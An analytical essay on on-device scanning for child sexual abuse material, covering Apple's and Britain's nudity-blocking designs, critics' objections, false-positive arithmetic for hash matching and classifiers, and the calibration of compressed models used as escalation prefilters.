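Escalation corrects a device's mistakes by showing someone else what the device found. Some critics consider that disclosure worse than most of the mistakes. They would let a local model warn its user, blur a picture or block it, but never report anything. Others object to the scan itself because they think searching everyone's phone does harm even when it finds nothing.

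### Warnings that nobody else receives

A nudity filter on a phone examines a picture that the phone already holds, so no new person gains access to it. If the filter only warns, the user can also correct its mistakes. Someone who receives a blurred beach photo can uncover it and see that the filter was wrong. The user acts as the second stage of review, immediately and usually with more context than a stranger would have.

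Apple's Communication Safety takes roughly this approach. According to Apple, when a child receives a picture that seems to contain nudity or gore, the phone blurs it and shows a warning. The child can message a trusted adult, leave the conversation or block the sender, and must confirm that they want to see the picture before the phone reveals it. The phone also intervenes before a child sends such a picture. A teenager can still view or send the picture, but a child under 13 needs a parent's passcode to view it if the parent has set one.

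Apple's original design gave parents a larger role. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) write in *Bugs in our Pockets* that Apple planned in August 2021 to warn users under 18 about naked pictures and to inform the parents of those under 13. They objected that these messages could reveal that a child was gay before the child had chosen to tell anyone. Apple dropped the idea and later promised that "no notifications are sent to the parent or anyone else" (MacRumors, *Apple Expanding iPhone's Communication Safety Feature to More Countries*, 2023). Parents are now involved only through the passcode, when a young child asks to see the picture.

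With iOS 27, Apple added a way for children to report the sender when the phone detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call. Reporting sends the picture to Apple for review, and Apple may then inform the police or act against the sender's account. The child, not the classifier, decides whether to escalate.

### Britain's plan to block nude images

The British government wants companies to do more than warn users about nudity. iClarified's *UK Wants Apple to Implement System-Wide Nudity Blocking by Default* (2025), citing the Financial Times, described an early version of the plan that December. The Home Office was expected to urge companies to build nudity detection into their operating systems and stop users from taking or sharing explicit pictures until they proved they were adults.

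In June 2026, the UK government gave Apple and Google three months to act. Apple had already introduced age checks in Britain and turned on its safety features for anyone it had not verified as an adult. But *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* said that the nudity detection did not cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging services. It required companies to fill these gaps without "threatening privacy or collecting any data".

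In September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that both companies had made "significant commitments", but the government still judged these insufficient (*Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*). Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* that officials had orders to start drafting a bill, with no timetable. According to the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, the law would require devices to block nude images in every feature and app, including the camera. The block would be on by default, and only an adult who had passed an age check could remove it. If the companies do all this themselves, the government will reconsider whether it needs the law.

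| Design | What the phone does | Who can override it | Who else learns of the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2021 design | Warns | The child | Parents of children under 13 |
| Communication Safety in 2026 | Blurs and warns | A teenager, or a parent if a passcode protects a younger child | Nobody, unless the child reports the sender or asks for help |
| British plan | Blocks | Only an adult who passes an age check | Nobody |

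To support a block in the camera, the government cites a finding that 91 percent of online child sexual abuse reports recorded in 2024 contained material that children had made themselves, often because someone had groomed or coerced them. A block can stop a child from taking such a picture, whereas a list of known images cannot detect a new one. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and compiles hashes of them, supports the plan for this reason. Its Report Remove service received 19 reports of sexual extortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025, though some of that rise may come from more children knowing about the service.

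A mistaken block does more harm than a mistaken warning. A 16-year-old who needs to photograph a rash for a doctor could get past a warning but not a block. Because no data leaves the phone, nobody at Apple or Google would learn of the mistake unless the teenager complained.

### Why some critics count the scan itself as the harm

Abelson and colleagues are 14 specialists in computer security and cryptography, including Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key encryption. They contrast client-side scanning, which searches everybody before anyone is suspected, with an ordinary police search, in which officers first suspect someone and then obtain a warrant. They call client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed" and want the law to treat it like wiretapping.

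On-device scanning examines innocent people's content even if, as a defender could argue, their phones reveal nothing about it. Similarly, a machine that copied only illegal letters would still have to open every letter. Abelson and colleagues add that people may speak less freely if they suspect their own phones of reporting what they say, but they do not measure this effect, so its size is uncertain.

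Scanning on a company's servers raises some of the same worries, but Abelson and colleagues argue that a server can check only what a customer sends to it. A scanner on the phone could reach private notes and photos that the owner never meant to share. Antivirus software also examines private files, but to protect the owner, whereas a scanner that reports its findings works against them.

Opponents of on-device scanning argue that it would expand for financial as well as political reasons. An average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which limits how many people the police can listen to. Once every phone has a scanner, looking for one more kind of picture costs almost nothing. A government that wanted to find dissidents could demand that the company running the scanner add pictures of protest leaders to the list of images it looks for. Outsiders would struggle to detect the change,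 because they would have to compare the list with the original abuse images, which the law forbids showing them.

In 2009, for example, the Chinese government required a program called Green Dam on all new PCs. The government presented it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug also let any website that a user visited take over the computer. Green Dam shows that a government can use a filter as cover for political surveillance. It is weaker evidence that a narrow system would expand in a country with independent courts. Companies have matched uploads against lists of abuse images for years, and Abelson and colleagues give no example of a government secretly adding political pictures to one. They argue that such an addition would be hard to notice because the lists are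 secret.

According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords objected in June 2026 that surveillance and censorship tools "never remain narrowly scoped". The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the British government's request concerned nudity detection and that adults could switch it off after verifying their age. But in the nine months to September, the plan grew from a request to a promised law, and from taking and sharing pictures to viewing them in any app. Apple's own filter has also expanded from nudity to gore. Critics were right that the scope would grow, but it has grown in public and so far not into surveillance, since the phone does not report its user in any version.

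Abelson and colleagues say that their analysis holds regardless of whom the system notifies, even if it merely stops the user from doing something. This seems too broad, because someone who wants to frame an innocent person or locate a dissident needs a report to leave the phone. A warning that users can turn off is more like antivirus software. The British block falls in between, because the government would choose what it blocks and a teenager could not refuse it. The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images* notes that privacy experts already describe the plan as on-device scanning.

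### The scientists' letters

In September 2025, more than 500 scientists signed a letter making similar objections to the European Union's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Regulation, which opponents call "Chat Control". They argued that on-device detection "inherently undermines" the protection of end-to-end encryption, however engineers build it. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, quotes this passage in *‘Danger to Democracy’*.

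Another letter had 594 signatures by December 1, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal*, 2026), and more than 650 a day later (Alvy, *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, 2026). The signatories argue that detectors make too many mistakes and that attackers can fool them. They describe perceptual hashing, the method Apple chose in 2021, as much less precise and secure than its supporters first claimed. They add that the company's staff may see a flagged picture, followed by an organization such as NCMEC, and that it may be stored for years even if it turns out to be legal.

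The signatories compare such a system to a camera in every living room that detects domestic arguments and sends the footage to the police, who decide whether anyone has broken the law. They support the European Parliament's position that authorities should analyze only the messages of suspects identified by a judicial authority. Abelson and colleagues are stricter about the method and object even to a scanner that stays dormant on every phone until a judge activates it, because criminals or foreign governments could exploit it in the meantime. They would require police to obtain a court order first and then install the scanner on the suspect's phone.

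### Whether thresholds and human review answer the objection

A match threshold addresses part of the living-room comparison, because with Apple's threshold of 30 matches, almost no innocent person would have had a stranger examine their photos. The comparison fits a classifier for new images much better, since one high score could be enough to send a family photo to a reviewer.

Human review protects people from false reports, but in the living-room example the review itself invades their privacy, because the police have to watch the footage to find out whether it is a police matter. A more careful reviewer makes fewer false accusations but still sees just as many private scenes. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't help someone who mainly objects to a stranger seeing the footage.

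Neither the threshold nor human review does much to prevent the scanning from expanding. The company sets the threshold and employs the reviewers, so a government that can force it to change the list may also be able to force it to lower the threshold. Abelson and colleagues point out that Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centers under a state-owned company's control and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Reviewers still help somewhat, because any of them could tell a journalist about a secret political search.

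The objection to searching people without suspicion applies even if the threshold is perfect and the reviewers are honest. How much weight it deserves is a question of values. Someone who thinks an automated check is harmless when it reveals nothing will accept Apple's design if its safeguards hold, but someone who thinks the police need a reason before they search will reject it however low its error rate.

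### The reply from child-protection organizations

Child-protection organizations answer that not scanning harms children. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would require platforms to detect, report and remove abuse material. Until recently, many companies did this voluntarily in Europe under a temporary exemption from privacy law. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* records that after privacy law first prohibited such detection in December 2020, reports concerning the EU fell by about 58 percent until lawmakers created the exemption. Two days before the exemption expired on April 3, 2026, the IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) warned that children would feel the consequences "from day one".

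Encryption appears to have a similar effect. The NZ Herald reported that the incidents companies disclosed to NCMEC fell 19 percent, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024. That comparison accounts for a new practice of combining related reports. Facebook had the largest drop, and NCMEC told a US Senate committee that the "likeliest factor" was the end-to-end encryption Facebook had begun to introduce in December 2023. If more services encrypt their messages and nobody scans on the device, this decline should continue.

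A match with a known image gives the police a lead to someone who shares such pictures and may also have new ones or be abusing a child. The match does not by itself reveal a new victim, since child-protection organizations already have the picture. Such leads are the best argument against scanning only the messages of named suspects. If a company's report first draws attention to someone, a judge cannot name that person as a suspect until the report arrives.

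The figures show that scanning produces many reports which other sources do not replace, but not how many children those reports help. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 (*The Work Never Stops*, 2026), but many reports can concern copies of one widely shared picture. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2021 that proper statistics on outcomes did not exist, and they asked the authorities to publish how many cases led to an investigation, a prosecution or a conviction. Without such numbers, nobody can say how many children a 58 percent fall in reports leaves unprotected. People who oppose all scanning of people who are not under suspicion have to accept that it probably leaves some children unprotected.

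### Victims whom a local warning cannot help

Local-only filters also give the police fewer leads, and they fail many of the children in most danger. Abelson and colleagues point out that the great majority of threats to children come from relatives, friends and classmates, not strangers. A father who photographs his own child's abuse can pass the age check on his own phone and turn off the block. If he also controls the passcode on the child's phone, the software asks him for permission. The button for reporting a sender to Apple helps a child who recognizes the danger and can use the phone freely, but it does little if an abuser has persuaded the child to cooperate or inspects the child's phone.

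Keeping verdicts local also makes mistakes hard to count. Apple cannot tell from ordinary use how often its filter blurs harmless pictures or misses nude ones. Abelson and colleagues expect image scanners to make more errors with pictures of minorities, and they warn that such bias is harder to monitor on millions of separate phones than on a server. Researchers can run test pictures through a phone, but those may differ from the ones children send. Anonymous totals like the ones Meta collects for Scam Alert would at least show how often users overrule a warning, but Britain's demand that companies collect no data might forbid them.

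## How many innocent people get flagged

Mistakes that stay on a phone are hard to count, but European rules required companies that scanned messages on their own servers to report some figures. These figures give realistic values for estimating how many innocent people an on-device classifier would flag. That number depends on how rare real cases are and on whether a mistake about one photo makes a mistake about the next one more likely.

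### What a low base rate does to precision

Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). That is about one item in 370,000. Suppose that these 26,000 were all the real cases and that a classifier would catch every one. Its precision would then depend only on its false positive rate:

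| False positive rate | Innocent items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9,600 | 73% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 960,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 million | 0.27% |

At a false positive rate of one in a million, precision is 26,000 / 35,600, so about a quarter of the flags are wrong. At one in ten thousand, 37 innocent items are flagged for every real one. Microsoft may have missed some material that a better classifier might find, but even if there were ten times as many real cases and the classifier caught them all, precision at one in ten thousand would rise only to 21 percent.

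Given these numbers, such a classifier can't be trusted to report people by itself, but it could still escalate items for review. If a review costs $5, as in the earlier example, checking all 986,000 flagged items costs about $190 per real case. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, a person with 10,000 photos would get one false flag on average, and 63 percent of such people would have at least one innocent photo sent to a reviewer.

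The European Commission gets the relationship between precision and the false positive rate wrong. It says a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, has 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Neither figure can be calculated from the other without the base rate, which is the share of scanned items that are CSAM. If the classifier catches every real case, the two figures agree only when about one item in eleven is CSAM, which might be true of a test collection. On Microsoft's content, 99 percent precision would require a false positive rate of about one in 37 million.

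For hash matching, the false positive rate also depends on the length of the list. Each photo is compared with every listed image, so doubling the list roughly doubles the chance of an accidental match. Lewis's *Revisiting First Impressions* made this point about Apple's test of NeuralHash, because Apple had not disclosed how long its list was.

### What thirty matches are worth

With a false-match rate of one in a million per photo, the expected number of false matches, λ, is 0.1 for an account with 100,000 photos. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 false matches, the threshold Apple planned, is about 3 in 10^63.

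With an error rate of one in ten thousand, λ is 10. That is too large for the earlier shortcut, so one has to add up the chances of exactly 30 matches, exactly 31 and so on:

chance = e^(−λ) × (λ^30 / 30! + λ^31 / 31! + …)

The result is about 2.5 in ten million, or 250 out of a billion accounts of this size. The threshold would therefore make even a rather poor classifier tolerable if its errors were independent.

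But people often take several pictures of the same scene. If one of them falsely matches a listed image, the others may well match it too, because their hashes should be the same. Suppose that errors still affect one photo in a million but always come in groups of ten similar photos. The account then has 10,000 groups, and the expected number of false groups is 0.01. Three groups are enough to reach the threshold, and the chance of that is roughly

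0.01³ / 3! ≈ 1.7 in ten million

or about 165 accounts in a billion. The average error rate has not changed, yet grouping the errors does almost as much damage as making the classifier a hundred times less accurate. Larger groups are much worse:

| Photos per group | False groups needed | Chance of reaching 30 | Innocent accounts per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 3 in 10^63 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 in 11 trillion | 0.0001 |
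| 10 | 3 | 1 in 6 million | 165 |
| 15 | 2 | 1 in 45,000 | 22,000 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 in 300 | 3.3 million |

If the error rate is one in ten thousand and the errors also come in groups of ten, about 8 percent of these accounts reach the threshold.

This is why the independence of errors matters more than the threshold. Thirty false matches with the same cause are no stronger evidence than one. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of one in a million, a threshold of 8 would meet Apple's one-in-a-trillion promise for this account. If errors come in groups of ten, the chance of a false flag at a threshold of 30 is about 165,000 times what Apple promised, while a threshold of 50 would meet the promise. Designers cannot tell which threshold is high enough without knowing how errors cluster.

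A very high threshold would be safer for innocent people, but it would miss more offenders. In 2024 Google reported 503 accounts to NCMEC under the European rules and identified 1,824 items of CSAM. If those accounts sent all the items, at most 45 of them could have sent 30 or more, so a threshold of 30 would have missed at least 91 percent of the accounts. People may store more than they send, so the same threshold might miss a smaller share of accounts if it were applied to photo libraries.

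A better remedy is to count how many different listed images an account has matched. Ten pictures of one birthday cake that all match the same listed image would then count once. This would not help if many of a person's photos are prone to false matches for the same reason, such as their subject.

### Whether real errors cluster

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found that NeuralHash makes more mistakes with some subjects than with others. They ran it on 202,599 pictures of celebrities and on as many pictures without people. No two different pictures in the set without people had the same hash, but there were 12 such collisions among the faces. After heavy blurring there were 270, and in two cases five different pictures shared one hash.

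A NeuralHash code has 96 bits. If each bit were an independent coin flip, it would take about 280 trillion pictures, on average, before two different ones got the same code. It took about 70,000 pictures of faces. Faces produced one value much more often than the other for 30 of the bits, and about one in seven pairs of bits was correlated. As a result, the 96 bits separate faces only about as well as 31 random bits would. Apple told Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that it had reproduced all their results.

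Someone whose library is mostly portraits may therefore have a higher error rate across thousands of photos. Lewis anticipated this in 2021, noting that a general algorithm does not necessarily treat all images uniformly and that Apple had revealed almost nothing about its 100 million test photos. Lewis also called that sample fairly small, but this objection is weaker because the sample was large enough to measure a low average error rate. The average doesn't show whether the errors would be concentrated among a few people.

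Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 100 million faces, about 5.5 percent would share a hash with a different face. That figure comes from comparing every picture with every other one, whereas a scanner compares pictures with a list, so it is not a rate of false accusations. They found 12 false matches among about 20.5 billion possible pairs, or one for every 1.7 billion. If ordinary photos matched a list of a million images that often, Apple would have found about 58,000 false matches in its 100 million photos, but it found three. At the face rate, a list of only about 50 images would produce three false matches. Frontal portraits apparently share hashes far more often than the mixture of photos that Apple tested.

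The same distinction affects the most quoted figure in this debate, a PhotoDNA false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion. The European Commission repeats it from testimony by Hany Farid, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel object that Farid did not explain how the figure arose. Among their 20.5 billion pairs of faces, they found one false near-match on the stricter of two settings and 32 on the looser one. The stricter result is compatible with the figure if it refers to pairs of images. At one in 50 billion pairs, checking photos against a list of a million images would falsely flag about one photo in 50,000. If the figure instead refers to photos checked against a whole list, the claim is far stronger, and one test of this size cannot confirm it.

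They also found that NeuralHash gave different codes to about 65 percent of the near-identical faces that should have matched. This is bad for the police but good for innocent people, because a false match in a burst of ten photos might spread to only a few of the others. The groups of ten in the calculation above are a plausible bad case, but nobody has published how large such groups are in real photo libraries.

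### Repeated readings in the Apple Heart Study

Heart monitoring offers a real-world test of how much repetition helps. In the Apple Heart Study, which Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues published in 2019, Apple Watches checked the wearer's pulse at intervals for signs of atrial fibrillation. The watch alerted the wearer only if five out of six readings within 48 hours were irregular.

Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of the 419,297 participants, or 0.52 percent, received an alert. The investigators sent them a patch that records the heart's electrical signal. Of the 450 people who returned usable recordings, 34 percent had atrial fibrillation while wearing the patch. The other alerts may still have been correct, because the condition can come and go and participants put on the patch an average of 13 days after the alert.

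A fairer comparison uses readings the watch took while people were wearing the patch. When a single reading was irregular, the patch showed atrial fibrillation at the same moment 71 percent of the time. This rose to 84 percent when the watch had enough irregular readings for a new alert. Requiring repeated irregular readings raised the odds of a correct result from about 2.4:1 to about 5:1.

Independent readings would have raised the odds of atrial fibrillation far more. If an irregular reading were ten times as likely during atrial fibrillation as at other times, four further irregular readings would multiply the odds by 10,000. In the study, the odds roughly doubled. The comparison is rough, since all these people had already received one alert and some of the single readings also contributed to new alerts. But the result makes sense if the mistakes have lasting causes. Someone with frequent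 extra heartbeats may have an irregular pulse in every reading, so taking five more adds no new information.

The requirement for repeated readings may still have prevented many alerts. The study had no group that received an alert after a single irregular reading, so it cannot show how many.

### What the companies report

The European Commission collected error ratios for 2023 and 2024, but each company calculated its ratio differently:

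| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Share of automatic flags that human reviewers did not confirm as CSAM |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Share of items Meta acted on that it later restored |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of automatic grooming flags on which moderators took no action |

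Google's ratio is the easiest to interpret. It covers only hash matching, and subtracting it from 100 percent gives a precision of 99.5 percent for 2024. Meta's ratio counts only mistakes that users appealed and Meta then reversed, so the true ratio is probably higher. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, was looking for grooming and for new abuse images, which hash matching cannot find.

None of these figures is a false positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of innocent items the company scanned. Google, Meta and Yubo did not provide that number. Microsoft provided it but said it had too little data to calculate an error ratio. It reported only that it had reversed initial decisions connected with 34 items.

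If real cases were as rare in Google's content as in Microsoft's, Google's precision in 2024 would imply a false positive rate of roughly one in 67 million. Apple measured about one in 33 million. These similar rates suggest that hash matching on ordinary content produces far fewer false positives than the one in a million that Apple assumed as a precaution.

Yubo's ratio is not similarly reassuring about classifiers for new content. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand on Yubo involves grooming and that the software catches them all. A 13 percent error ratio then implies a false positive rate of about one in 6,700. If the same software scanned content in which real cases were as rare as in Microsoft's, fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be correct. A company therefore cannot assume that a classifier will be as precise on everybody's phone as it was on a risky service.

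In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer uses Yubo's figures to argue that scanning flags thousands of innocent users. Yubo confirmed 4,484 cases in 2024, which would imply about 670 mistaken flags if the 13 percent applies to all of them. That is fewer than Breyer suggests, but Yubo is a small service. Breyer also says the true error rate is 50 to 75 percent, citing the German police and a former European commissioner. That rate is about a hundred times Google's ratio, mainly because of what the police count.

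### Why "not criminal" does not mean "misclassified"

Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024. Of these, 106,353 (52 percent) were criminally relevant under German law, according to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025). In 2023, just under half were relevant, based on 89,336 relevant reports in the Bundesregierung's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025) and a total of 180,287 from the European Commission.

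Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC and that about half were not criminally relevant. The number of reports had not collapsed after Europe's exemption for voluntary scanning expired in April, partly because several large companies kept scanning on other legal grounds. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, called the irrelevant reports *Falschmeldungen* (false reports).

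Some irrelevant reports may be classifier errors, but a report can also be irrelevant when the classifier was right. American companies report pictures covered by American law or their own rules, and some of these may be legal in Germany. Similarly, Sweden told the European Commission that not all the reports it receives reflect crimes under Swedish law. If software correctly matches a listed picture that is legal in Germany, the match is a success under Google's method, but the BKA counts the report as irrelevant.

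Even a report of real CSAM does not always identify an offender. Germany's federal government mentions people whose phones automatically downloaded a picture from a group chat, and parents who found a picture on their child's phone and forwarded it to warn the school. Prosecutors can now drop such cases. The BKA might still have counted these reports as relevant, so its 52 percent is not the share of reports that identified a guilty person either.

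Later stages reduce the numbers further, again for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president as saying that the agency passed about 16,000 cases to the German states in 2024. One case can combine several reports about the same user, as Sweden also noted, so the other 90,000 relevant reports were not necessarily useless.

*BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes a real misclassification in which the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, one of them apparently a documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. The BKA admitted the mistake only after Meister asked about it. This case shows that an automated process can go badly wrong, but a single case can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

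The German figures therefore measure how often scanning sends the police something that is not a crime, not how often classifiers are wrong. The user may not care much about the difference, since either way strangers have looked at private material that broke no law. A more accurate classifier would prevent only the misclassifications. To prevent the rest, someone would have to check each case against the law of the user's country before reporting it.

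### What data would settle the dispute

Companies should publish how many items they scanned, flagged and confirmed, separately for each technology. In the European Commission's data, companies gave one combined error ratio for all their tools, and only Microsoft and LinkedIn disclosed volumes. The Commission adopted a standard reporting form in November 2024, but the companies did not use it, saying it had arrived too late.

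A company could test whether errors cluster by comparing volunteers' photo libraries with hashes of harmless pictures, so that nobody would need to handle illegal ones. Suppose a million accounts hold 100,000 photos each, and one photo in a million is falsely matched. If the errors were independent, about 155 accounts would have three or more false matches. If the same number of errors came in groups of ten, about 10,000 accounts would have at least ten. The difference is large enough that a much smaller trial could detect it.

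Educated Guesswork asked Apple to publish how much the false matches of NeuralHash and the planned second hash overlap. If the second hash also accepts half of the images that NeuralHash wrongly accepts, it only halves the number of false matches. Someone should also repeat the tests on faces, using real CSAM lists. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organizations with access to such material, but had received no positive response when they submitted their paper.

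Police forces could record whether they rejected a report because the software misidentified the content, because the content is legal in their country, or because there is too little information to investigate. This would quickly show how much of the German 48 percent is classifier error. They should also follow the remaining reports to their outcome. *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions from the far-right AfD, asked how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. Those numbers may not exist. When other AfD members asked in 2025 how many cases prosecutors had dropped, the government replied that national statistics generally do not break down closed proceedings by offense.

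## Whether a compressed model's score can set the escalation threshold

The escalation threshold of 0.005 in the earlier cost example was based on the assumption that one in 200 items with that score is a real case. Scores from a compressed model on a phone may not match real frequencies in this way, even if the model is as accurate as the original.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if 80 percent of the items it scores at 0.8 are real cases, and likewise for every other score. Engineers check this with a reliability diagram. They sort test items into bins by score, then plot the share of real cases in each bin against the bin's average score. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

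Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share of real cases − average score|

Suppose a model scores 60 messages at 0.1, of which 6 are scams, and 40 messages at 0.9, of which 28 are scams. In the low bin the share of scams is 0.1, the same as the score, so the gap is 0. In the high bin the share is 0.7, so the gap is 0.2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percent. For models that choose among several options, researchers usually compare the top option's score with how often that option is correct.

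ECE can be misleading when real cases are rare. Suppose 9,990 of 10,000 messages are harmless and score close to 0, while the other ten score 0.9 although only one is a scam. The ECE is 10/10,000 × 0.8, or 0.08 percent, which looks excellent even though nine of the ten high-scoring messages are harmless. For a prefilter, calibration matters most near the escalation threshold, and an average over all items is a poor measure of calibration there.

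The usual repair is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw number *z*, called a logit, for each option, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T* before the conversion:

probability of option *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Engineers choose the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit a set of labeled examples. A *T* above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it, but the top option stays the same. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that *T* is usually above 1 because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

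### Why scores can change when answers don't

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, so each weight has 256 possible values at 8 bits and 16 at 4 bits. Pruning removes weights or whole layers, and distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs.

Any of these can change the logits without changing which option scores highest. If a model gives "scam" a logit of 4 and "harmless" a logit of 0, the probability of a scam is 98 percent. If compression shrinks both logits to a quarter of their size, the answer is still "scam", but the probability falls to 73 percent. For a harmless message with a scam logit of −8 and a harmless logit of 0, the same shrinkage raises the scam probability from 0.03 percent to 12 percent. With an escalation threshold of 0.5 percent, the phone would now send that message and nearly every other one to the server. Dividing the logits by a temperature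 of 0.25 would restore the original probabilities.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, observed almost exactly this. They compressed Laya, a model with 421 million weights that reads a text and gives a probability for each of several possible answers, and tested it on 1,494 items:

| Change to the model | Accuracy | Decisions changed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | – | 5.8% |
| 8-bit weights | 87.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
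| 4-bit weights, a separate scale for every 32 | 85.8% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| 4-bit weights, one scale per matrix | 25.3% | 75.6% | 3.5% |
| Top 4 of 28 layers deleted | 87.5% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Top 6 of 28 layers deleted | 87.2% | 0.7% | 39.1% |

Deleting six layers hardly affected the answers but made the scores far too low. A company that checked only accuracy would have missed this problem, but checking only ECE would have been a worse mistake. The model with the lowest calibration error was wrong three-quarters of the time, and its error was low because its scores roughly matched its poor accuracy.

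A temperature of 0.24, chosen using labeled examples, reduced the ECE of the six-layer cut to 2.8 percent. Khan and Tiwari could also choose a temperature without labeled examples, by matching the compressed model's probabilities to the original's, which gave an ECE of 3.6 percent. But on questions with a set of answer options absent from the model's training, the ECE after temperature scaling with labeled examples was still 14.8 percent, about twice the original model's. The items were synthetic and language models wrote the labels, so the exact figures may not apply to real messages.

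### What happens to the deferred cases

Khan and Tiwari also let the version with eight layers deleted answer when its top score was high enough, and otherwise passed the case on to the full model. They set the threshold on familiar kinds of questions so that at most 1 percent of the final decisions would change. The average number of layers used shows how many cases were passed on:

| Kind of question | Passed on, raw scores | Passed on, recalibrated scores |
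|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 38% | 5% |
| New answer options | 100% | 16% |
| Public benchmarks on other subjects | 100% | 79% |

With raw scores, the short model escalated every unfamiliar question, which protected accuracy but saved nothing. An overconfident model would make the more dangerous error of keeping cases it should have escalated.

Language models have a similar problem when deciding whether to answer at all. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, compressed eight models to 4 bits and tested them on nine benchmarks. Depending on the method, calibration error rose in 58 to 74 percent of model-benchmark pairs. In one test, the models judged whether a question could be answered from a given passage. Models compressed using general text samples agreed with the originals on only 74 percent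 of these judgments. When most of the samples were ones the original model was unsure about, agreement rose to 85 percent, or 94 percent excluding one small Llama model that did especially badly.

Yang and colleagues point out that temperature scaling cannot correct these changed classifications, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Moving the threshold can help if compression has shifted all the scores in the same direction. If compression has given a harmless message a higher score than a scam, no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores will fix that.

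Compression can also make a model's scores worse at ranking cases. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) converted four mammography classifiers to 8 bits. One network's accuracy fell by one point, from 69.5 to 68.5 percent, but its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, fell from 0.784 to 0.721. Disagreement between the compressed model and the original was the best warning of a mistake. In another network, the quarter of predictions with the most disagreement was 30 points less accurate than the rest, while the quarter with the lowest confidence was 17 points less accurate. A developer can compare the two models before release, but a phone that can't run the original can't do so.

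Quantization does not always do such harm. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared the logits of image classifiers before and after conversion to 8 bits. In 964,920 comparisons, the median error was 0.0002 and the largest was 0.16. A logit shift of 0.16 moves a score of 0.50 only to 0.54. In tests of models that link images and text, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantization could improve calibration if the original training data were well curated, but that quantizing the part that processes text raised calibration error by 98 percent.

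*Amortized-Precision Quantization for Early-Exit Vision Transformers* (Fang, Chen and Chen, 2026) explains why the results vary so much. Quantization can change a decision to stop or continue only if it shifts the score by at least the distance to the threshold. The number of changed decisions therefore depends on the size of the shifts and on how many items score close to the threshold. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, six kinds of compression changed an average of 23 percent of the decisions in the least confident fifth of items and under 3 percent in the most confident fifth.

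A distilled model's scores depend on what it learned to imitate. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a student trained only on its teacher's top answers is calibrated against those answers. A score of 0.95 then means a 95 percent chance that the teacher would agree, not that the answer is right. Distillation can still help, as Karjol and Hanna (2026) found in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* when they trained two small detectors of pedestrians and cyclists and converted both to 8 bits. Both found about 42 percent of the road users, but the distilled one had a precision of 75 percent and the other 65 percent. Karjol and Hanna call this better calibration, but they did not measure calibration error. The advantage also disappeared when they gave the ordinary training labels more weight.

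### The same model on different phones

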